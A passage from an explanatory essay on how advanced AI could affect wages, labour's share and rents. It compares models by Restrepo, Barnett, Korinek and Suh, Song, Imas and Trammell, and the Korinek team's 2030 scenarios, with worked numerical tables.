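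Workers may be worse placed than horses were in one respect. A reader commenting on *What about the horses* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, while starting up another AI takes about 20 minutes. The reader compares this to the mass production of engines, and suggests that it did more to displace horses than any uniform advantage at pulling things.

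### Restrepo's model of full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out long-run pay from two premises. The first is that AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, though some tasks may need an enormous amount. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines and the model sets no separate limit on the number of machines. The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

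He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy and doing science. Supplementary work doesn't have to expand. An economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of theatres, and although people might wish there were more, tickets needn't become unaffordable. Hospitality and crafts may also be supplementary.

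As compute grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside. Suppose an hour of nursing takes AI 10 units of compute. Once AI is doing some of the nursing, an hour from a human nurse frees 10 units for other uses, so the nurse adds exactly as much to output as 10 more units of compute would. The same is true of every other kind of bottleneck work. Before, more compute could make a nurse more productive, because the economy needed both. Now the two simply add up:

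output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

In the long run, each additional unit of compute adds a constant amount of output, A. If 10 units of compute can do a nurse's work, a hospital won't pay the nurse more than those units would cost. People whose supplementary work AI hasn't taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their work.

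Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute and A is 1.

| Compute | Total output | Total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Workers can buy just as much in the last row as in the first, but the economy has grown about fiftyfold without them. Restrepo's title comes from the effect of losing workers. If half of them stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the last row output would fall by only half a percent.

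With enough AIs, comparative advantage no longer leaves some kinds of work entirely to people. Suppose the office grows to 1,000 AIs, still with ten people on the phones. The AIs could write 60,000 reports an hour, but customers would still get only 20 calls answered. If the business needs more of both to grow, another call soon becomes worth more than the 1.5 reports an AI would give up to answer it. AIs then start answering calls too, until a call is worth exactly 1.5 reports, and a person who answers two calls an hour earns the value of three reports. The people still only answer calls, while AI does both jobs. Restrepo notes that Ricardo, who devised the original two-country example of comparative advantage, needed only one of the countries to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

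How soon the labour share would collapse depends on how much compute it would take to match a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times the world's current compute. At 2.6-fold growth a year, roughly the recent rate, compute would reach that level in about 12 to 17 years, when the labour share would be around half. This would happen sooner if AI needed fewer calculations than a brain, and later if power or chips ran short.

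Individual workers could have a hard time before that point. If compute is the main limit, AI takes over tasks gradually, and total pay rises as it does. If software is the main limit, an occupation's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its members could do. The electrician whose pay rose to $45 because no machine could wire a house would lose that premium once a machine could do it.

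Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what would happen if some physical work always needed a person. If physical and cognitive work each receive a fixed half of income, physical workers keep half of an ever-growing economy. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, as most of the evidence suggests, physical workers' share would rise towards 100 percent. A few essential tasks that no machine could do would therefore reverse Restrepo's result.

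If those tasks are only very hard to automate, they protect human workers only temporarily. In Bara's illustration, AI can do the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. But that assumes compute grows by 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, AI could do the physical work after 19 years.

### Barnett's case for very low wages

In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of compute adds as much to output as the last. Barnett thinks it would add less, because AI workers need other things to work with. He starts from a standard formula, called a Cobb–Douglas production function:

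Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

In the equation Y = A × L^a × K^b, Y is total output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. AI that can replace any worker counts as labour. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the wage is proportional to A × (K/L)^0.4. Multiplying labour by 100 while capital and technology stay the same divides the wage by 100^0.4, or about 6.3.

The table shows what would happen to a wage of $30 an hour, at today's prices, if technology stayed the same. In the last two rows, land receives 10 percent of income, capital 35 percent and labour 55 percent.

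| What grows | Hourly wage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 |
| Labour, 100-fold | $4.75 |
| Labour and capital, 100-fold | $30 |
| Labour and capital, 100-fold, on the same land | $18.90 |
| Labour and capital, a million-fold, on the same land | $7.50 |

In the short run, the outcome depends on how fast capital can grow. Kording and Marinescu report that capital in the United States grew 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about 138 years, and wages would be low for most of that time. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, because it could build its own workers and use them to build factories. If capital grew that fast, a hundredfold increase would take less than seven years. Barnett's short-run argument is strongest if AI workers multiply quickly but construction stays slow.

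Better technology could also make up for a shortage of capital. To cancel the 6.3-fold fall, A would have to rise 6.3-fold, which would take 93 years at 2 percent growth a year but 10 years at 20 percent.

Barnett expects technological progress to stop holding wages up eventually, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the limits on production, and each additional AI worker lowers wages a little further.

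Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long. People starved or had fewer children, workers became scarcer, and pay recovered. With AI in the labour market, wages could instead fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett estimates a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. These estimates are judgements rather than results of the formula, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers.

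### Is AI labour or capital?

Some of Barnett's critics say his formula should count AI as capital, because it is a machine that people buy and own, like a power loom. If capital rises a hundredfold while labour stays the same, the $30 wage rises to about $189. Wages also rose in the past, even though looms and trains replaced many workers.

The formula gives $4.75 or $189 depending on this choice, and who owns the machine doesn't determine which choice is right. A machine raises pay if people are still needed to get the benefit of it, as a train needs a driver. Barnett's AI doesn't need anyone, and it would also take the new jobs that earlier machines left for people. Barnett's treatment is therefore right if AI can do everything, though history supports the critics for any AI that leaves essential work undone.

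The same critics expect people to move into more senior roles as AI improves. A programmer would manage a team of AI programmers, and later perhaps run a company staffed by AI. When AI can run the company too, people would own it and set its goals. This could be a very pleasant life, but by the last stage people would live on profits rather than wages, which is consistent with Barnett's claims about pay.

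Critics also find it absurd that people in a civilisation close to the limits of technology couldn't afford food, but whether they could depends partly on land. Suppose a plot could either feed a family or hold computers that earn $100,000 a year after all costs except rent. The owner will lease it for computers unless the family can pay as much, and a family whose work is worth $5,000 a year can't. More efficient farming wouldn't solve this if the computers became more profitable at the same pace. Barnett makes a similar argument about land throughout the solar system.

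On Earth, data centres can go in deserts or perhaps at sea, so it would take a vast number of them to displace enough farmland to make food unaffordable. Electricity and city land could become expensive much sooner. If the family owns the plot, it gets the $100,000, even though its work is still worth only $5,000.

Maxwell Tabarrok challenges a different part of the model, Barnett's assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. He takes this to mean that AI replaces the same number of workers in every occupation, so an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even people with and without degrees aren't perfect substitutes, since the elasticity of substitution between them is just under 2. If AI's abilities are uneven, more AI lets people specialise where AI's advantage is smallest, so each person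 produces more. He concedes that their pay could still fall if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises.

Evidence from current technology supports him. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI raises wages while lowering the labour share across the range of elasticities that other researchers have estimated. Wages fall only if AI and people are much closer substitutes than those estimates imply.

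But uneven abilities are not enough to keep pay rising once AI can do everything. Restrepo's model already allows for them. Replacing a nurse might take a thousand times as much compute as replacing a clerk, and people specialise in the work that is hardest for AI. This raises the cap on their pay but doesn't remove it. The estimated elasticities also come from economies where many tasks need a person. Low-skilled workers can't easily replace surgeons, which is part of why the two groups aren't close substitutes, but an AI company could use the same chips for either job.

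Maxwell Tabarrok would worry if AI's intelligence stopped improving while robots got much better. Robots of roughly human ability that were still fairly expensive could then take many jobs without speeding up technology or adding much to total income. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

### Why Restrepo's average wage rises and Barnett's falls

Restrepo proves that total pay would never fall below its level before AI. Average pay wouldn't either, since the number of workers in the model is fixed. Suppose a typical 1 percent of workers moved to a place without AI and worked as they used to. They would produce as much as they once earned. Moving them couldn't raise total output, because a competitive economy already uses people and compute where they produce most. So they must add at least that much to the economy with AI, and they are paid what they add.

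The proof needs three assumptions:

- Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.
- Doubling both of them doubles output.
- Markets are competitive enough to put workers where they add most to output, and pay them what they add.

Barnett keeps the third assumption and drops the first. In his model, AI labour also needs capital, and eventually land, so doubling labour alone less than doubles output. The exponent on capital, b, measures how much this matters. If b were 0 and a were 1, a hundredfold increase in labour would leave the wage at $30, as in Restrepo's model. If b is 0.4, the same increase lowers the wage to $4.75.

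The earlier example of a good made with an hour of labour and $10 of land and energy shows the same difference in prices. If the wage falls from $20 an hour to 10 cents, the good costs $10.10, and a worker needs 101 hours to earn enough to buy it. If the good needed only labour, its price would fall from $20 to 10 cents with the wage, and an hour's work would still buy it. Restrepo's average wage can therefore hold up even when AI labour costs almost nothing.

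Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy relies on other finite resources, because people who left the AI economy would have to compete with it for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help produce more energy and find more usable land. He adds that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. But a tenant's pay might fall while the landlord's income grew.

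Restrepo's result is not a safe prediction about wages, because every real economy uses land and equipment. It does show that competition from AI can't make workers poorer as a group unless something else is also scarce. Barnett suggests good candidates for what that could be, but whether wages fall in a given decade depends on how fast the economy can build more of what is scarce or invent ways to need less of it.

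Even if Restrepo is right about the average, many people could earn less. If nurses' pay rose from $30 an hour to $60, and the pay of an equal number of programmers fell from $30 to $5, the average would still rise.

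## Work that people want done by people

Restrepo argues that a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that could do the same job. That limit doesn't apply when the customer wants a person to do the work. A couple who want a human band at their wedding won't get one from a robot, even if it plays every song perfectly. Imas expects such jobs to multiply. He thinks that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend much of the money they save on things whose value depends on who provides them. He calls this the relational sector, and he includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and the arts in it.

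Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. Food got cheaper, people could only eat so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Spending by today's rich hints at where the money might go next. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

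In an experiment Imas also ran with Kristof Madarasz, people said they would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but only 21 percent more for an AI-generated one. Imas thinks AI involvement makes a work feel reproducible however few copies exist.

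These results don't fully support his argument. The first is about exclusivity, which a private beach can provide without any workers. The second compares a unique print with a copy of the same kind, so the 44 percent doesn't measure how much more people would pay for human art than for AI art. Neither result has much to do with nurses, because patients rarely value them for being exclusive.

*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people rated the same picture, labelled as human-made, more highly when they saw it beside pictures labelled as AI-made than beside other human-made ones. Columbia Business School suggests that artists could therefore charge more by stressing that they used no AI. That would work only as long as buyers could trust the label.

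### Why a customer might insist on a person

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines did every task better than people. One of his three answers is comparative advantage, which would leave people with work, though it may pay almost nothing. The other two concern how the work is done, regardless of its result.

People may prefer a human because they admire the mind behind a painting or enjoy watching someone push against human limits. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since 1972. People may also want empathy. Software has become very good at recognising emotions, but a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel them too. Susskind warns that professionals often overestimate this demand. Many people who used to see an accountant now use a tax program, because they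 only wanted a finished tax return.

People may also believe that a human ought to do certain work, such as sentencing a criminal, even if they have no personal preference. Some think only a person can bear responsibility for the decision. Susskind thinks such a belief can last only if it doesn't depend on how well the work is done. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their reasons well should change their mind once AI explains its reasons better, but someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to imprison anybody, however wisely, would have no need to.

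He doesn't estimate how many jobs this would support, and says no economic law guarantees enough demand to keep everyone in well-paid work. Tastes could even reverse, and listeners might seek out music because a machine composed it.

### When the machine is cheaper and better

Some jobs have survived the invention of machines that can do all or part of the work. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* starts with the player piano, which was invented in 1895. More than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, the highest number since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1 percent over a decade.

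The examples are less comforting than they look. A reader replied that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are now little more than half as many musicians per person. The survival of waiters is weak evidence that diners want human company, since a tablet can't carry plates. EIG concedes that price and quality sometimes matter more to buyers than having a person do the work. Recorded sound put the musicians who accompanied silent films out of work, and factories make most furniture even though craft fairs are still popular.

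The economist Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that most human services take up the customer's time as well as money, so even a free one may not attract customers. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free. If machines could provide a far better evening's entertainment, someone who went to a free concert would have to give that up. The argument is strong for music and conversation but weaker for childcare, which gives the customer time back.

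### How much of their income people would spend on it

Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could in principle absorb nearly all spending. He describes a person's satisfaction as

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person has and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work at most 1. L can't grow much, because there is at most one worker per person, whereas K can grow without limit. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would bring. With L fixed at 1, the shares of spending work out as follows.

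| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that they would pay very little for more, while another hour of live music is worth as much as ever.

Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because the formula assumes nobody invents anything new. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. But people then invented cars and telephones, and singers still receive a tiny part of world income. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 but has under 20 percent now, because rivals kept inventing alternatives. AI would make it much easier to invent such alternatives.

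People would also spend money on scarce things other than human work. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, twice as much as all the wages in arts, entertainment and recreation. Some people would spend any amount on a longer life. The very rich might also compete for status by owning the largest companies, and they wouldn't need to hire anyone once machines could run those companies.

Imas rightly objects to treating performers as typical, since education, care, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million Americans, close to a third of the labour force. But families hire nurses and teachers today largely because no machine can do the whole job. All these jobs have a personal side, and nobody knows how many would remain if a machine could do everything else in them better.

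The two economists disagree less than it seems. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink and argues only that it will remain substantial. Trammell expects that share to fall towards zero in the long run, but leaves open whether pay would rise or fall. As in Restrepo's model, workers could receive a tiny share of a much larger economy and still earn as much in total as they do now, though a few famous entertainers might get most of those earnings.

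### Reserving work by law

A government can keep people in a job even if every customer would rather use a machine. Whether this would keep wages up across the economy depends on how automation affects pay. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

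Pay then depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Investment adds machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh's model starts with machines doing about 61 percent of tasks. If that rose to 70 percent with no new machines, their equations imply that the wage would fall by 17 percent. If the stock of machines doubled at the same time, the wage would rise by 56 percent. Without new machines, people would stop being scarce once automation reached about 82 percent of tasks. They would then earn only what a machine earns for the same work, a little over a third of the starting wage.

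| Scenario | What machines can take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever reaching the end | Rise about 2 percent a year indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
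| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows 18 percent a year while the wage stays at its new low level. Even in the hopeful first scenario, where people always have tasks that machines can't do, wages peak after about ten years if a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives a tenth of income. Automated research, however, can raise wages by improving technology.

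The speed of automation matters even if it never reaches every task, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI (2024)* also stresses. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take on 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse.

A government could therefore support wages by keeping some tasks for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call work that society keeps human "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that cared only about wage growth would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first but would eventually give up almost everything that full automation could have added.

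Reserving a few thousand judgeships for people wouldn't have this effect. In the model, people who do the reserved tasks can charge a lot because the rest of the economy can't produce much without those tasks. A law requiring a human signature on every property sale might work that way, but reserving the delivery of singing telegrams for people would mostly reduce how many are sent, because other production doesn't depend on them.

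Such laws could also become hard to defend. Korinek and Suh cite Korinek and Juelfs, who point out that if AI judges were plainly fairer, a defendant could reasonably ask why a biased human was deciding the case. Korinek and Juelfs also imagine robots that people can't tell apart from human priests. These would be an even greater threat to jobs that depend on people's preference for humans than to jobs protected by law, since a parishioner who wants a human priest has to be able to recognise one, while a licensing office can check a birth certificate.

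A parliament can repeal a law that reserves work for people, and customers may buy the same service from a country that has no such law. The law can also require that a person do the work without ensuring that it pays enough to live on. One commenter on *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* gives notaries and jury duty as examples of work that the law reserves for humans, but nobody could live on what American courts pay jurors. Customers' preference for human work needs no enforcement, but it supports a job only while they keep that preference and have the money to act on it.

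### Who would pay

In the same discussion, Byrnes says the only human jobs he finds even remotely plausible alongside superintelligent AI are those that appeal to human customers. He thinks people who sell only to one another gradually run out of money, and these jobs would still have that problem. In a town where nobody owns any share in AI, people might spend 60 cents of every dollar on one another's haircuts, lessons and meals, and 40 cents on things that machines make elsewhere. If they start with $100 of savings, $60 of it becomes a neighbour's income, then $36, then about $22, until they have no dollars left to pay for the haircuts they still want.

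If $100 a week comes in from outside, from dividends, state payments or rich visitors, it supports $150 a week of work within the town, because each person who receives money spends part of it on other townspeople's work (60 + 36 + 21.6 and so on). The townspeople can still buy only $100 of machine-made goods a week, however much they work for one another.

Byrnes is right that the jobs depend on the outside income and can't replace it. But he goes a little too far in concluding that it hardly matters whether people with such an income can get jobs. The haircuts and lessons are worth having, and a neighbour without dividends could earn some of the money by working.

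The number of jobs also depends on how many people have that income. If 1 percent of households received nearly all of it, each would have to hire the workers from 99 others to keep everyone employed, and a family can use only so many tutors, cooks and musicians. One reader of Imas's essay objects that it assumes the gains will reach the general population. EIG expects redistribution to bring a surge in demand for services provided by people, and calls spreading the income a political problem rather than an economic one.

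Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries, and he worries about poorer countries that depend on selling them goods. If machines sewed the shirts, a town in a poor country with a shirt factory would lose its foreign customers and have few rich families nearby to cook for or teach.

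## Who receives the income

When an accounting firm replaces a $60,000-a-year bookkeeper with AI that costs $1,000 a year to run, the bookkeeper loses $60,000 and other people gain $59,000. Who gains depends on competition among AI companies and among accounting firms. If only one company sells AI that can do the job, it can charge the firm almost $60,000, and its owners get most of the money. If several companies sell equally good AI, its price falls towards $1,000. The accounting firm then keeps the saving as profit, unless its clients can find a cheaper rival, in which case it has to cut its fees and the clients get the saving.

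The clients then spend the money on something else. Much of it becomes wages again if they eat out more or hire carers, but it becomes rent if they all bid for the same few flats near the station.

The owners of a very productive machine may receive little of the income from what it helps produce. Thanks to combine harvesters, corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but shops charge $4 for a pound of corn chips. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and retail, which still take a lot of human work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses this example to argue that labour's share of income could even rise if AI became vastly cheaper than people at some tasks while people still did the others.

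That would require competition among AI companies as well as essential work for people to do, which full automation would remove.

### When cheap goods raise rents

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models what happens to scarcity rent, the income from owning something whose supply cannot easily grow, as machines make other goods cheap. The model has three goods. Machines make the first, at a price that falls as the machines improve. The second is fixed in supply, like land in a good location. The third is a general resource that people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. Everyone starts with some of this resource, and some also own land. Nobody has a job, so people live entirely on what they own.

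The main result is an equation for the total rent on land:

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

M is the economy's total stock of the resource. People buy a quantity X of automated goods at price q, which leaves M − qX. β measures how much people value land, and γ measures how much they value consuming the resource directly. Total rent therefore rises if people spend less on automated goods.

Suppose M is 1,000, β/γ is 0.5, and automation cuts the price of the automated good from 1 to 0.10.

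| | Automated goods bought | Spending on them | Left over | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 400 | 400 | 600 | 300 |
| People buy 5 times as many | 2,000 | 200 | 800 | 400 |
| People buy 10 times as many | 4,000 | 400 | 600 | 300 |
| People buy 15 times as many | 6,000 | 600 | 400 | 200 |

Landowners gain only if people's purchases of the cheaper good grow more slowly than its price falls. When everyone has the same preferences and owns the same amount, rents rise if having 1 percent more of the good makes another unit worth over 1 percent less to people, because they then spend less on it. If another unit loses less than 1 percent of its value, they spend more on the good and rents fall.

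In Song's simulations, land prices rise in the first case, stay the same in the second and fall in the third. All the numbers in the paper come from simulations of invented economies, so they illustrate the theory but are not predictions of how much anyone's rent will change.

When a product gets much cheaper, its share of the economy can shrink or hold steady. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't want 40,000 times as much of it, so lighting is now a very small part of their spending. Computing's share of output has stayed roughly level since the mid-1980s because people found new uses for it about as fast as it got cheaper. Nobody can yet say which pattern AI's products will follow, so the common prediction that AI must make land more expensive is too confident.

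Song calls the automated good abundant only when meeting demand for it takes almost none of the economy's resources. A low price isn't enough, because people may buy so much that total spending stays high. Even abundance in this sense doesn't give anyone access to land. In the model, a household's share of residential land is a weighted average of its share of the money left after households buy automated goods and its share of land ownership.

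Suppose ten households are equally well off except that one owns all the land. With the same preferences as in the table, they put a weight of two-thirds on the automated good and one-third on land. The owner uses 40 percent of the land, and each of the others rents 6.7 percent. These shares would stay the same if the automated good became free.

What else a household owns matters too. If the landowners are pensioners with little else and their tenants are rich, dividing the land equally makes access to it less equal, because land was the pensioners' only advantage.

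Song also finds that owning compute may not pay forever. Chip owners earn rent as long as the supply of chips limits how much people can have, however good the software is. If a fixed number of chips became productive enough to do everything people wanted, the rent on them would fall almost to zero. Chips are therefore a riskier source of income than land, even though they were scarcer than land for AI companies in 2026.

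The model assumes that competition passes lower costs on to buyers and that the supply of land is fixed, although higher rents might encourage people to build more flats. Its households also start with something to spend. Someone who depends on wages could be far worse off, like the worker who had to work 101 hours to buy a good costing $10.10.

### How far labour's share could fall

Alex Tabarrok argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that AI may require surprisingly little redistribution, because a smaller share of a bigger economy can be worth just as much. If output per person grows 2 percent a year without AI and 5 percent with it, then after ten years it is about 34 percent higher with AI (1.05¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Labour's share could then fall from 60 percent to about 45 percent, and workers as a group would still earn as much as they would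 have without AI. With 10 percent growth, the share could fall to 28 percent.

He then works out how much money workers would need to make up any shortfall in three stylised forecasts. In a pessimistic one based on Acemoglu's work, growth is only 2.1 percent and labour's share falls to 56.6 percent, which leaves a gap of 2.7 percent of GDP. In one based on Amodei's views, growth is 10 percent, but labour's share falls to 22.9 percent and the gap is 5.3 percent of GDP. In the forecast closest to Tabarrok's own view, growth is 4.1 percent, labour's share is 51.4 percent, and there is no gap.

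The growth rates and the shares are both assumptions, and other combinations are much worse for workers. If growth reached only 3 percent while labour's share fell to 45 percent, workers' total pay after ten years would be about 17 percent lower than without AI. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution would be very difficult if AI greatly reduced labour's share without raising growth.

Timing also matters, because the calculation compares only the end points. With 5 percent growth, output is just 9 percent higher after three years than it would have been. If labour's share had already fallen to 45 percent by then, workers would earn 18 percent less, and it would take them another seven years to catch up.

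### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate growth and labour's share of income together, so they can't choose a convenient value for each separately. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in making AI look powerful and its harms look manageable. However, the paper states its assumptions openly, and anyone can change them in an online version of the model.

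Each scenario makes assumptions about how much work AI can affect, how much of that work firms use it for, how much it saves, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. By 2030, firms use AI for 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI does 90 percent of those tasks without a worker and creates no new ones for people.

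| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

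In the substantial scenario, income moves from workers to owners. AI fully automates 9 percent of tasks (three-quarters of 12 percent), and new human tasks replace a quarter of those. This shifts about 4 percent of national income from labour to capital. Spending then moves towards the tasks people still do, which returns about 1.2 percentage points to labour. But firms also compete for machines, which raises the return on capital and lowers labour's share by about 0.9 points. Labour's net loss is a little under 4 points, almost as much as the American labour share fell in the four decades after 1980.

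In the extreme scenario, workers' total income barely changes, although nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model's results are roughly as follows for 100 workers who would each have earned $60,000.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| In cognitive jobs | 60 people on $60,000 | 47 people on $53,100 |
| In other jobs | 36 people on $60,000 | 41 people on $80,200 |
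| Unemployed | 4 people | 12 people |
| Total pay | $5.76 million | $5.78 million |

The total is almost the same because the gains of electricians and others happen to cancel out the losses of accountants and other cognitive workers, who together lose 31 percent of their pay. Replacing their lost pay would take about 9 percent of GDP.

In the model behind these figures, everyone within a group earns the same, and an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's wage. Real career changers usually start nearer the bottom of the pay range. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside reviewers criticised the model for not following individual workers. Some of them also doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

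Tabarrok thinks the paper makes the adjustment look too hard, because an accountant can retire and a young person can train as a nurse instead, without either becoming unemployed. That would help over ten years, but he accepts it wouldn't do much by 2030. If careers last about forty years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Over three and a half years, retirements could cover a fall of about 9 percent in cognitive employment, but the fall in the extreme scenario is 21.5 percent.

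How quickly wages adjust affects who bears the loss. If employers could cut pay immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, and those still in work would earn slightly more than without AI.

The near-zero change in total pay isn't robust either, because it depends on how readily investors supply more machines when the return on them rises. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30 percent higher than without AI if investors supply as many machines as firms want at the usual return, and 9 percent lower if they respond weakly. Workers do worst when AI replaces many people without saving much money. In one such case, where investors also respond weakly, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers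 lose an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would then take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. Twenty-four percent thought AI could already build and maintain a software product as well as a skilled professional, and 58 percent expected it to be able to by 2030. But people expected its use to lag behind its abilities. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent.

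The survey measures public expectations, which are weak evidence of what will happen. Respondents also disagreed widely. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time those tasks take.

### Would firms run out of customers?

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the economic model does not account for whether anyone can afford the extra output. Many people think affordability is the basic problem with automating everyone's job, since workers are also customers.

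In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the worry with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing and harvesting, so the workers lose their income. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, or 200 items in all. The machines could produce 10,000, but nobody would pay for the rest.

He then gives a numerical example of a less extreme version. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, owners spend 20 cents, and another $38 of spending doesn't depend on income. When workers receive 60 percent of income, people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar, and output settles at $100 (38 ÷ 0.38). If workers' share falls to 5 percent, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise the $38 to only $40, because people have limited use for more of the same goods, and output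 falls to about $52 (40 ÷ 0.765).

Owners could, however, invest what they don't spend on themselves. To keep output at $100, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to over half. Imas thinks that is unrealistic without many new opportunities, but he doesn't expect the economy to shrink. His result requires labour's share to collapse, rich people to run out of things they want, interest rates to be unable to fall far enough, and governments to do nothing about it. In an interview for Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, he draws on his research into exclusivity to argue that a rich person with every comfort will still pay for something nobody else can have.

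A smaller change could still cause a recession. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study an economy where workers spend all their income and owners save much of theirs. In their model, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and lets the economy produce 10 percent more.

| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
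| After AI, real interest rate unchanged | 93 | 53 | 40 |
| After AI, central bank maintains full employment | 110 | 63 | 47 |

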